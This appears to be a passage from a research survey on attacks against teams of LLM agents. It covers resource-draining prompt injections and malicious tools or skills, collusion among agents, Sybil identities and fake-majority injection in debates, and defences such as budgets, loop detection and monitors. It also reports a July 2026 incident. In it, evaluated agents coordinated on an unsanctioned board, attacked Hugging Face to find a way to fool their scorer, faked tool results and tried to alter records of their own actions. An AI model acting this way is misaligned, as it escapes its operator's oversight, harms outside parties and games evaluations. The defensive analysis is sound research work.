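This calculation assumes that agents reread everything, nobody summarises or removes old posts, and each agent calls its model once per round. An agent that uses tools may call its model several times in a round, and three calls would triple the total. Sending the message only to the three other attendees of a meeting would reduce the total to 150,000 tokens. Showing agents only the new posts may save little, because many agents' software resends the whole conversation to the model at every call.

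Caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores the work of processing the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. If a cached token costs a fraction $f$ of the normal price and each agent has its own cache, the planted message costs as much as

$$n\,m\,\bigl(1+(R-1)f\bigr)$$

tokens at full price. With $f = 0.1$, an assumed discount, the 500,000 tokens cost as much as 140,000, which is still 14 times the length of the message. Caching does nothing about overflow, because a cached token takes up as much of the context window as any other.

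### A loop that spreads

An attacker can also get the agents to produce the filler themselves. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-copying prompt that also acts on the agent sending it. The agent reads its own response and repeats it in a loop, and its neighbours start to do the same. The researchers call an agent blocked once it produces nothing else.

They argue formally that every agent reachable from the first will eventually be blocked, but this assumes that every model obeys the prompt. So they measured the share of agents blocked in AutoGen and Camel teams on four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each attack ten times, starting from a random agent. For comparison, they used a simpler injection that tells an agent to repeat its last action many times and to ask others to do the same. The ranges below cover the different models and, for broadcast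 teams, both frameworks.

| Team | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the simpler injection |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to all, 3 agents | 63–100% | 70–100% |
| Broadcast to all, 5 agents | 22–98% | 62–90% |
| Broadcast to all, 10 agents | 30–92% | 31–64% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% |

In small broadcast teams, CORBA blocked slightly fewer agents than the simpler injection, although Zhou and colleagues present it as the stronger attack. Averaged over models and frameworks, it blocked 80% of agents in teams of three and 72% in teams of five, compared with 83% and 74% for the injection. CORBA did better than the injection in teams of ten (61% against 47%) and where the text had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Teams arranged in a star were the most vulnerable, probably because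 the central agent can pass the prompt to everyone. The attack peaked there after about four turns, compared with four to eight in the other arrangements.

A model that monitored the agents' messages intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. This is weak evidence about how hard the attacks are to detect, because the monitor was instructed to look for violence, pornography and general safety hazards, and a blocked agent produces neither violence nor pornography. Ordinary software could detect an agent that keeps sending the same text. The experiment also measured how many agents were blocked but not token use or delay, and all its models are old. It therefore shows how a loop can spread, but not how many tokens or how much time a loop would waste in a team today.

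### Correct answers at a higher price

A blocked agent stops doing useful work, which somebody may notice. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agent still completes its task. The attacker runs an MCP tool server that presents an ordinary request as a procedure with several stages, and the agent must send a long piece of text at each stage. After the last stage, the server returns the correct result.

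Providers can limit the length of each answer, and in this experiment the limit was 16,384 tokens. An attack that inflates one answer cannot exceed that limit, but an attack spread over six tool calls can reach six times as much, or about 98,000 tokens. Across six models and two sets of test questions, the attack raised average output per question from 87–1,298 tokens to 57,000–90,000. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which averaged 87 tokens without the attack. The agent went through the long procedure and solved the task in 76% to 96% of cases, compared with 84% to 100% solved without the attack.

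The attack also slowed the service for other users. In tests, harmless work on the same hardware ran at about half its usual speed, because the long conversations filled memory that the server needed for everyone's requests. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since nothing in them was harmful or off topic.

These experiments used a simulator in which each agent had one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar method in a working installation of OpenClaw. The attack came through a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. The table gives medians for ordinary requests and for the most demanding version of the attack.

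| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, attack | Increase | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4× | $0.02 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9× | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1× | $0.19 to $1.01 |

The increases are much smaller than in the simulator, partly because OpenClaw agents can run code. DeepSeek and Gemini wrote scripts to generate the long text, so their output stayed below 4,000 tokens. Most of the cost came from sending the skill's instructions and every earlier exchange back to the model at each step. Gemini's 16.4-fold increase is also uncertain, because a directly matched pair of runs showed an 8.9-fold increase, with a delay of 56 seconds. At this setting, Claude's conversation also outgrew the context window, the software had to compress it, and the agent never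 returned the expected answer.

More than 90% of the additional input was cached, but the listed costs don't include any discount for caching. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the increase in input costs would fall to about 3.1 times for Claude and 2.3 times for DeepSeek. For Gemini, the discount would lower the bill but leave the increase at 16.4 times, because the cached share of its ordinary requests was just as high.

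Neither study tested a team of agents. In a team, a worker caught in such a procedure would return a correct answer late, and the other agents would see only the delay. If all ten agents installed the skill, its instructions would also take up space in every call they made, even when none of them used it.

### Budgets, expiry and loop detection

A budget for each task limits the total bill, and adding one for each sender limits how much of that bill a single member can cause. If each scheduling agent may post 2,000 tokens per round, a malicious member that uses its full allowance for five rounds adds 300,000 tokens of reading, compared with 1.5 million if it could post 10,000 tokens per round. Sender budgets require authenticated names, since otherwise Charlie's agent could post under Alice's name and use up her allowance. They also don't stop an outsider whose long web page an honest member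 copies onto the board, because the software counts those tokens against that member's budget.

Expiry limits how often agents reread a message. The board can keep every post while the software stops sending older ones to the models. If posts expire after two rounds, the planted message adds 200,000 tokens instead of 500,000. But Alice's preferences expire too, unless her agent repeats them or the team keeps them in a short list of agreed facts. An attacker can also repost the filler, so expiry works best with sender budgets.

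Loop detection looks for calls that repeat without making progress. The simplest version compares each call with earlier ones and stops the agent when the tool, input and result all match. This should catch an agent that CORBA has blocked. It can miss the procedure in *Beyond Max Tokens*, where each stage has a new number and the server reports progress. It can also stop an agent doing legitimate work, such as checking every minute whether a colleague has replied. A better test is whether anything has changed outside the conversation, such as a new booking appearing in the calendar, though an agent doing research may read for a long time before it changes anything.

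Several frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found limits that were missing, disabled or in the wrong place. For example, if each agent stops after ten turns but the orchestrator restarts it until a reviewer approves the result, the number of attempts is still unlimited. Hou and colleagues recommend setting deadlines and capping turns, retries and the size of the message history, with each limit covering the whole loop.

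Some teams also use a model to check every message. The agents share this checker, and *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single poisoned document can overload it and delay every agent that depends on it.

### Limits tied to the task, and the risk of a hard cap

A hard cap gives an attacker a second way to stop the team, by using up the cap. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, limits on tokens and tool calls kept the cost down, but for most models the attack still often succeeded and used as much of the allowance as it could. If the scheduling team stops at 500,000 tokens, the single planted message in the earlier example is enough to stop it.

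*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by tying the limits to the user's task. A trusted program outside the agent divides the task into fixed subtasks before work begins. Each subtask gets one allowance, which the program estimates from normal runs and never renews, even if the agent restarts or changes its plan. The program also decides when a subtask is complete by checking records, such as an order in a database, and ignores claims of progress from the agent or its tools.

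Before every call to a model, the program works out the most that the call could cost, counting the input and the longest permitted answer. It reserves that amount and refuses the call if too little remains. If call $a$ has a maximum cost of $q_a$ and an actual cost of $c_a$, then $c_a \le q_a$, and total spending can never exceed the overall cap $H$:

$$\sum_a c_a \le H$$

A tenth of $H$ goes into a separate recovery pool. If a subtask runs out of money or the program detects a loop, the program can rebuild the agent's context from verified facts, without the hostile content, and let the agent continue by drawing on this pool. It allows three such attempts per run.

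Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks in areas such as retail and telecommunications. When there was no attack, agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks both with and without the defence, and the defence barely changed the number of tokens they used. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Reduction with defence | Change in tasks completed |
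|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool replies | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Filler that stays in the context | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| False errors that cause retries | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The percentages partly reflect how many tokens each attack had added. Unattacked agents used about 179,000 tokens, so the false errors had added only 39,000, and the defence removed about 29% of that increase. It removed about 65% of the increase from persistent filler and 96% of the increase from oversized replies. Retries are harder to limit because retrying is often the right response to an error.

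The researchers also ran the defence without its recovery pool, and the results support the objection to hard caps. On average across all attack strengths, agents completed only 21% of tasks under persistent filler, 23% under oversized replies and 31% under false errors. With the pool, they completed 58%, 64% and 55%. Agents with no defence still completed 57% of tasks under the strongest persistent filler, so in that case the cap without recovery reduced task completion more than the attack did.

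Recovery is still limited. The attacks used between 19% and 39% of the pool, but they followed a fixed pattern, and an attacker who knew about the three attempts could try to trigger a fourth interruption. The system also needs software that can verify when a subtask is complete, and this is easier to verify for an order than for a research report.

Chen and colleagues tested single agents. A budget is harder to divide when agents share a board. If each of the fifteen meetings had its own budget, an attacker who exhausted one would stop only that meeting. This works only if the software loads each meeting's messages only for its attendees and charges their cost to that meeting's budget. If every agent reads the whole board, filler about one meeting still uses up context and money that the other meetings need.

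## Collusion: members who serve a hidden goal together

Suppose Bob's and Charlie's agents privately agree to keep their users out of early meetings, even if this inconveniences everyone else. On the shared board they act like the other eight agents, posting preferences, suggesting slots and booking the meetings they own. Every message carries a valid signature, and each suggestion sounds reasonable. A check on either agent alone would probably find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the agreement between them.

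Private coordination can also be harmless. Bob's and Charlie's agents might exchange messages to avoid booking the same room, which helps everybody. An error that both agents make because they run on the same model isn't collusion either. If Charlie secretly controls both agents, they form a Sybil coalition.

The remedies differ too. Cutting the private channel may break up a deal but won't correct a shared flaw. Checking who owns each agent would expose Charlie's second identity, but not a deal between agents with different owners.

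### Measuring a hidden goal

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, present a framework for measuring collusion, built on Terrarium. As in Terrarium, the team has a joint objective, here called $F_n$. A coalition $S$ of at least two agents is $\Delta$-collusive if its choices cost the team at least $\Delta$:

$$F_n(x_n^\star) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S \oplus \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

Here $\tilde{x}_S$ stands for the coalition's choices, $\bar{x}_{-S}$ for everyone else's, and $\oplus$ joins them into one complete outcome. In theory $x_n^\star$ is the best possible outcome for the team. That outcome is usually impossible to find, so the researchers use the one the same team reaches without collusion. If the scheduling team scores 82 without collusion and 76 with it, the loss is 6.

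This formula includes neither a goal nor communication. Two incompetent agents could also reduce the team's total by 6 points, and the formula would not detect a coalition that took the best slots without changing the total. The framework therefore adds a description of the agents' goals and a measure of who gains.

An agent may care partly about the team and partly about the coalition. If $F_c$ is the hidden goal, the weight $\lambda_i$ states how much agent $i$ cares about it:

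$$F^{(i)}_{\lambda_i}(x) = (1-\lambda_i)\,F_n(x) + \lambda_i\,F_c(x)$$

The agent serves only the team at $\lambda = 0$ and only the coalition at $\lambda = 1$. Suppose schedule A is worth 10 points to the team and 2 to the coalition, and schedule B is worth 8 to the team and 6 to the coalition. An agent with weight $\lambda$ values A at $10 - 8\lambda$ and B at $8 - 2\lambda$, so it prefers B when $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

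The weight $\lambda$ is the auditor's shorthand for how an agent behaves, and language models don't calculate it. It can differ from the weight implied by the agent's instructions. Nakamura and colleagues define unprompted collusion as a case in which the instructions imply $\lambda = 0$ but the behaviour implies $\lambda > 0$. The reverse also happens when agents instructed to collude make plans together but fail to carry them out, which the researchers call collusion on paper.

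To measure who gains, the researchers calculate each agent's regret. This is how much more credit the agent could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i \oplus \tilde{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde{x})$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's reward. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Take a team of four, with regrets of 0.1 and 0.1 for the coalition and 0.4 and 0.2 for the others. The averages are 0.1 and 0.3, so the coalition's advantage is 0.2.

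An advantage does not prove collusion, since some pair of agents will do better than the rest in any team. The researchers deal with this by choosing the pair in advance and comparing it with control runs, but an auditor of a real team would not know which agents to compare. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tested every pair would expect about two false alarms in a team with no collusion.

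### Giving two agents a private channel

The main experiment tested whether agents start to collude when two of them can talk privately. In one task, the agents divide up work on a software project. Each agent claims at most one job. The team gains points for finished jobs, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when agents take jobs that suit them badly or when two agents claim the same job. The agents know their own skills and free hours but not each other's.

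Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, using the same model for every agent in a team. In the control runs, all agents shared a public channel. In the unprompted runs, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, but their instructions were unchanged and gave no hint that they should collude. In the prompted runs, the pair also learned that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. GPT-5.4 then scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

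| Change from the control runs | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 57.89% (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose conversation score rose by a point or more | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

There is solid evidence that most of these models will work for a hidden coalition when instructed to. The advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. If the instructions made no difference, each model's advantage would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the probability of 15 or more rises would be about 0.01.

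For the unprompted runs, the same calculation gives

$$P(X \ge 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{19} \binom{19}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} \approx 0.32$$

so a channel with no effect would produce a result at least this high about one time in three. Nakamura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the unprompted runs show more "hidden" collusion, in which agents gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Part of that pattern comes from the thresholds. Any rise in advantage counted, however small, while the conversation score had to rise by a full point.

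The evidence in the paper's statistical appendix, E.6, favors the opposite conclusion. The appendix compares runs with and without the private channel on the same versions of the task. With the channel, the conversation score rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on the task's own scale (interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is compatible with no change or a loss. The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mostly talk. This description is nearly the opposite of hidden collusion and fits the data better.

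Even the rise in the conversation score may not show collusion. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is small. The paper's example of an unprompted private message looks like ordinary teamwork: one agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests another job for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. In the prompted example, by contrast, an agent proposes to keep nudging the others towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it.

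The judge may also react to style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its score did not change from the control runs, while the wordier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than in the control runs. To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the transcripts. On two of the scales, the judge matched the human consensus about as well as a single person did. On the third, its rank correlation with the consensus was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a single person. That gap could be due to chance, but 36 transcripts are too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference.

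A private channel also lets two agents exchange more messages, which might help them divide the work better and end up with less regret even if everybody could read what they wrote. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of this added capacity. They also presented the private channel to the agents in the same way as the public one, so secrecy may not have influenced the agents much. A fairer control would give the same pair an extra channel that the whole team can read. If their advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

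The best evidence for unprompted collusion in actions comes from one model, GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers chose it because its advantage had risen a lot in the main experiment, then tested it on 50 versions of the task instead of 10. The advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the description suggests that the new analysis includes the original runs, which would make another high result more likely because the model was chosen for its high result in those runs. The researchers call the finding exploratory. Larger models also tended to show less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones, so a result for a small, old model is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

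### What makes a coalition effective

A coalition's power depends heavily on which agents belong to it. In the study's hospital task, department agents schedule patients, and one agent, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions one of three hidden goals and compared those that included the provisioner with those that had only departments. The figures below are regrets on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lower regret is better for whoever has it.

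| Hidden goal | Coalition with the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain while keeping the team's result intact | Team 0.04–0.09, coalition 0.02–0.08 | Team near normal, coalition 0.20–0.32 |
| Gain, whatever happens to the team | Team 0.04–0.09, coalition 0.02–0.08 | Team 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the team, even at the coalition's expense | Team 0.16–0.30 | Team 0.13–0.20 with GPT models, 0.07 with Kimi K2 |

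With the provisioner's help, a coalition could do well while the team's overall result looked the same as in runs without collusion, so anyone who watched only the total would have missed it. The departments had fewer actions available and often failed to reach their goal. In a real team, this is a reason to watch most closely the agents that control something everyone else needs.

Coalitions can also try to talk other agents into bad choices. The researchers tested three such tactics in the software task. In helpful misdirection, a colluder recommends a poor job as if it suited the other agent. In an authority nudge, it speaks as though it were the organiser. In a reciprocity trade, it presents a choice that benefits itself as a favour. For each tactic, the researchers published the coalition's average regret for all nine combinations of three models and three topologies. The table averages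 those figures.

| Tactic | Coalition's average regret | Combinations in which regret fell |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 5.09 | |
| Helpful misdirection | 4.58 | 5 of 9 |
| Authority nudge | 4.84 | 5 of 9 |
| Reciprocity trade | 5.71 | 3 of 9 |

The paper calls the reduction in regret significant, but judging by these numbers, the effect is small at best. It also reports that at least one tactic helped in every combination but one. However, at least one of three tactics would beat a single baseline by chance in about three combinations out of four. Persuasion sometimes backfired because the colluders converged on the same job and got in each other's way. In the worst case, it nearly tripled the coalition's regret.

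Collusion was difficult for some agents even without opposition. A pair of Kimi K2 agents gained little even though they chose first, when the best jobs were still open. In another test on the same model, a plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward produced a larger advantage than detailed instructions to deceive and manipulate.

Repetition had a clearer effect. In the meeting task, several colluding GPT-4.1-mini agents falsely claimed that one colleague was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The team's total score changed less, since the lie concerned only one colleague's meetings. When each colluder instead lied about a different colleague, the total score fell further but fewer agents believed the claims, particularly where they could easily check with one another.

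### Reading the private channel and checking claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a monitoring model reads the private channel and posts a report on the public board when it finds a suspicious agreement. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude, the monitor cut the coalition's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the monitor almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

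The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which job, whether or not the agreement affected anybody else. Bob's and Charlie's agents would therefore trigger it by arranging to avoid the same room. The experiment included only agents told to collude, so it provides no estimate of false alarms. A team that used this monitor would in effect be banning private agreements about work, which may be acceptable for some teams. The monitor could also miss an agreement, because agents can hide meaning in ordinary-looking text.

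The other defence checks claims against a reliable record. When the researchers showed every agent an unalterable copy of the absent colleague's real calendar, the share of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 8 in 40 to none in 40, even though the colluders repeated it just as often. This defence works without identifying the coalition, but only for claims that a trusted record can settle. It also exposes one person's calendar to the whole team. A tool that answered only whether she was free at a given hour would reveal less.

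### High prices without an agreement

Economists have studied collusion mostly among sellers, and Nakamura and colleagues note that algorithms that coordinate prices without human involvement make competition law harder to enforce. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would collude on prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Agents that set prices for competing firms soon charged more than they would have under full competition, although nobody had told them to collude. They saw one another's past prices but could not exchange messages. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably changed how high prices went, and avoiding price wars was part of the explanation.

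Agrawal and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) added a direct communication channel between sellers in a simulated market and found that it made collusion more likely. The degree of collusion also varied by model. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so the results show that language-model sellers can keep prices up, but not how readily current models would do so.

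These cases only partly fit the definition of collusion. Competing sellers are not a team, so they have no joint objective to betray, and the loss falls on their customers. An auditor can still measure the collusion by using the competitive price as the reference. If full competition would give a price of 12 and a monopolist would charge 18, sellers who charge 15 have moved halfway to the monopoly price.

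It is less clear whether sellers that never communicate are coordinating. Each may have worked out that cutting its price will provoke the other to do the same. Separating the agents and running the task again works for many suspected cases of collusion, but it would not answer the question here, because the sellers' only channel is the price. An experimenter could instead replace one seller with a program that cuts its price once, and see whether the other punishes the cut and then returns to the high price. Customers pay the high price either way, but a ban on communication would help only if the sellers were communicating.

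### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face together without any human telling them to. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on its own task from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

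Impossible tasks seem to have started it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to get flags without using the specified vulnerability. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

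Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping that data stored there would show it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the right flag. The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of it checked only the flag, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

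Many agents also joined the attack to help others, though they recognised that it was unethical and outside the scope of their task. They thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board, and they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own task and would benefit only other agents. The full text that METR (2026) published also describes a few trades, in which one agent offered to look after another's work in return for the same.

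The account of motives is less certain than the number of messages, which comes from a copy of the board. The investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. The investigators warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

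Whether this was collusion depends on which part of the definition one considers, and coordination is the easiest part to establish. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them reported a breakthrough. A single agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to it. Agents that only shared a flaw would not have depended on one another in this way. Still, the similarity of these agents may have helped them coordinate. About 95% ran on one unreleased research model, and METR notes that they often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks.

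The conflict with a team's goal is harder to establish because there was no team and no joint objective. If $F_n$ were the total score on the test, the loss $\Delta$ would be zero, since the attack left the scores unchanged. If $F_n$ were OpenAI's goal of a valid measurement within the rules, the loss would be large, but nobody has a formula for that goal. Coalition advantage has no clear meaning either, because the agents were not dividing up a common reward. They colluded against the organisation that ran them and at the expense of an outside company. The formal measures cover only harm to fellow members, so they would leave out most of what made the incident serious.

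The agents hid some of what they did. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they made no similar effort to disguise their reasoning.

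No human had told the agents to work together, which makes the incident a stronger case of unprompted collusion than anything in the 19-model experiment, though the agents did prompt one another. One of the four causes OpenAI lists for the behaviour is that agents adopted goals from other agents. In one example, an agent stopped because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The company believes the habit of communicating carried over from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. Its monitoring showed that serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A single incident, with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks, can't show how often agents would collude in ordinary work.

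Some agents eventually began signing their messages to prevent spoofing, after one posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action nobody wanted. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Authentication, which normally protects a team from outsiders, here helped a coalition give orders that its members could trust.

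## Sybil coalitions: one attacker behind many identities

Suppose the scheduling team is open to anyone and votes on which building to meet in. Six agents prefer the Computer Science Building. Charlie's agent and three others prefer the one next to his office, so Charlie loses six to four. He then registers three more agents under invented names and wins seven to six. Each new agent has its own key and signs its own vote, so nobody has forged anything, but the result is wrong because the team counts Charlie as four people.

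This is a Sybil attack rather than collusion because Charlie's agents all serve him from the start. Colluding agents have to reach an agreement and may break it, but Charlie's need neither an agreement nor a private channel.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, where members' computers store files for one another. A user might save a file with three members so that it survives if one of them fails, but the extra copies give no protection if all three members are the same machine.

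### What members can find out about one another

Douceur distinguishes identities, the names or keys that others see, from the parties behind them. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, a member can ask a trusted issuer, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur shows how testing and vouching fail, even in a model that favours the defenders because every message arrives and nobody can flood the network.

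A useful test has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as storing a large amount of data or solving several computational puzzles at once. But the weakest honest member has to be able to pass it too. If that member has resources $r_M$ and the attacker has $r_f$, the attacker can present at least

$$g = \left\lfloor \frac{r_f}{r_M} \right\rfloor$$

identities. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can solve 50 members' puzzles at once. A good test can hold the attacker to that number, but a harder one would exclude honest members.

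Even this limit holds only if all the tests happen at the same time. If Bob's agent tests one newcomer on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same computer can pass both tests and, given enough time, any number of them. Storage tests are a partial exception, because Bob's agent can keep asking each newcomer for random pieces of the data it was given. The attacker then has to go on storing all of it, but honest members also have to give up most of their storage.

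Vouching doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the team accepts anyone three members vouch for. An attacker with three times the weakest member's resources can get three identities through direct tests, then use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Three separate attackers working together can do the same if each has only the weakest member's resources.

Vouching also fails if honest members run their tests at different times. With $|C|$ honest members and $q$ vouchers required, an attacker with only the minimum resources can present $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities. For example, if there are nine honest members and three vouchers are required, the attacker can use a different name for each group of three members. All three names then have enough vouchers, even though every member tested honestly. This weakens any vote. If a voting rule tolerates up to a third of identities being faulty,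 and each attacker can hold three identities, the rule can withstand attackers making up only about a ninth of the parties.

Douceur concludes that without a trusted issuer of identities, a Sybil attack is always possible unless three conditions hold. All parties must have nearly the same resources, all of them must test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty parties in the whole system. He argues that a large distributed system can neither assume nor create these conditions. His argument does not rule out that a small team might meet them, or that a trusted issuer can prevent the attack.

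### When a new member costs cents

Douceur's reasoning applies to AI agents, but his conditions are even harder to meet. Parties with similar computers might once have had similar resources, but an attacker who rents access to a model is limited mainly by money, and a company's budget may be thousands of times an individual's. Testing everyone at once is also less effective, because a model provider can answer many requests in parallel. If a test costs two cents in model use, an attacker can take it under 1,000 names at once for $20.

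An attacker may not need a separate agent for each identity, since one agent can answer under many names. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts the cost of creating another agent identity near zero.

An issuer still works, and some teams already have one. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent from open environments with no central authority. An organisation that starts all ten scheduling agents itself knows how many there are, but anyone who lets strangers' agents join needs another way to count them.

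### Buying a majority

The number of identities an attacker needs depends on the number of honest members. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give the calculation for a system in which every identity has one vote. With $N$ honest identities, an attacker who wants a share $\tau$ of all votes needs

$$g_\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\tau N}{1-\tau} \right\rceil$$

identities. For half the votes this equals $N$, so a majority takes one more. The table assumes that the honest members all vote the other way.

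| Honest members | Identities for a majority | Cost at $0.15 each | Fee per identity that would cancel a $1,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | $1.50 | $100.00 |
| 100 | 101 | $15.15 | $9.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | $150.15 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | $1,500.15 | $0.10 |

An attacker therefore needs the fewest fake identities to outvote a small team. The number may be even lower in practice, because honest members often disagree. If the nine honest agents split five to four, two extra votes for the losing side reverse the result.

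*Deliberative Curation* gives new identities very little weight, and they can gain more only by contributing work that passes review. If a newcomer's vote counts for a twentieth of an established member's, outvoting nine established members takes 181 newcomers instead of ten. At two cents per identity, that still costs only $3.62. *Deliberative Curation* therefore says that a reputation system also needs other measures, such as limits on how fast identities can join. Low starting weight also leaves honest newcomers with almost no say at first.

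### Inflating a ranking

An attacker can also use extra identities to make an agent look popular. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking for a marketplace in which agents hire one another. The ranking combines usage (how often others call an agent) with competence (how well its callers report that it performs).

A simulation tested the ranking in a marketplace where a clique of five to ten agents preferred to call one another. The clique's members were mediocre, and slightly slower and riskier than average. After 36 rounds, a ranking based on usage alone gave the clique the largest share of the total score. The combined ranking gave it much less, and rankings based only on competence were relatively unaffected.

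The agents were simple statistical models, not language models. The clique inflated only the number of calls, and whether a call succeeded depended on the called agent's true ability. A real clique could also report successes that never happened, which would corrupt the competence score too. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose auditing 1% to 5% of the reported relationships to counter this, but the experiment did not test whether that would be enough.

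They also prove a limit on the clique's share of the usage score. In their formula, a fraction $\alpha$ of the score follows the calls, and the rest goes to all agents as a starting allowance. If the clique's share of that allowance is $v_S$, its usage score $x_S$ satisfies

$$(1-\alpha)\,v_S \;\le\; x_S \;\le\; \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,v_S$$

With $\alpha = 0.85$, a common setting for rankings of this kind, and equal allowances, a clique of ten among 100 agents could in theory take up to 86.5% of the usage score, so the limit offers weak protection.

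Another problem is that the lower bound grows as the attacker adds identities. If 900 fake agents join 100 honest ones, the fake agents together receive at least 13.5% of the usage score before anyone calls them. The allowance is meant to help users find good newcomers, but it also benefits fake ones. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest larger allowances for verified agents and limited influence for new ones, which would reduce the effect.

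### One message that looks like three answers

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to register extra agents. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) attacked such debates by planting text in material that one agent reads. The compromised agent then writes a single message formatted to look like several agents' answers, all with the same wrong result. The other agents mistake this message for a majority and tend to conform.

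In the main experiment, one of four agents was compromised and posed as two more. It ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and the team also used an ordinary model from the company Moonshot. Each debate lasted three rounds. The table's overall figures are averages over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Measure | No attack | MAD-Spear |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one set of mathematics problems | 100% | 26.67% |
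| Correct answers, logical fallacies | 86.67% | 46.67% |
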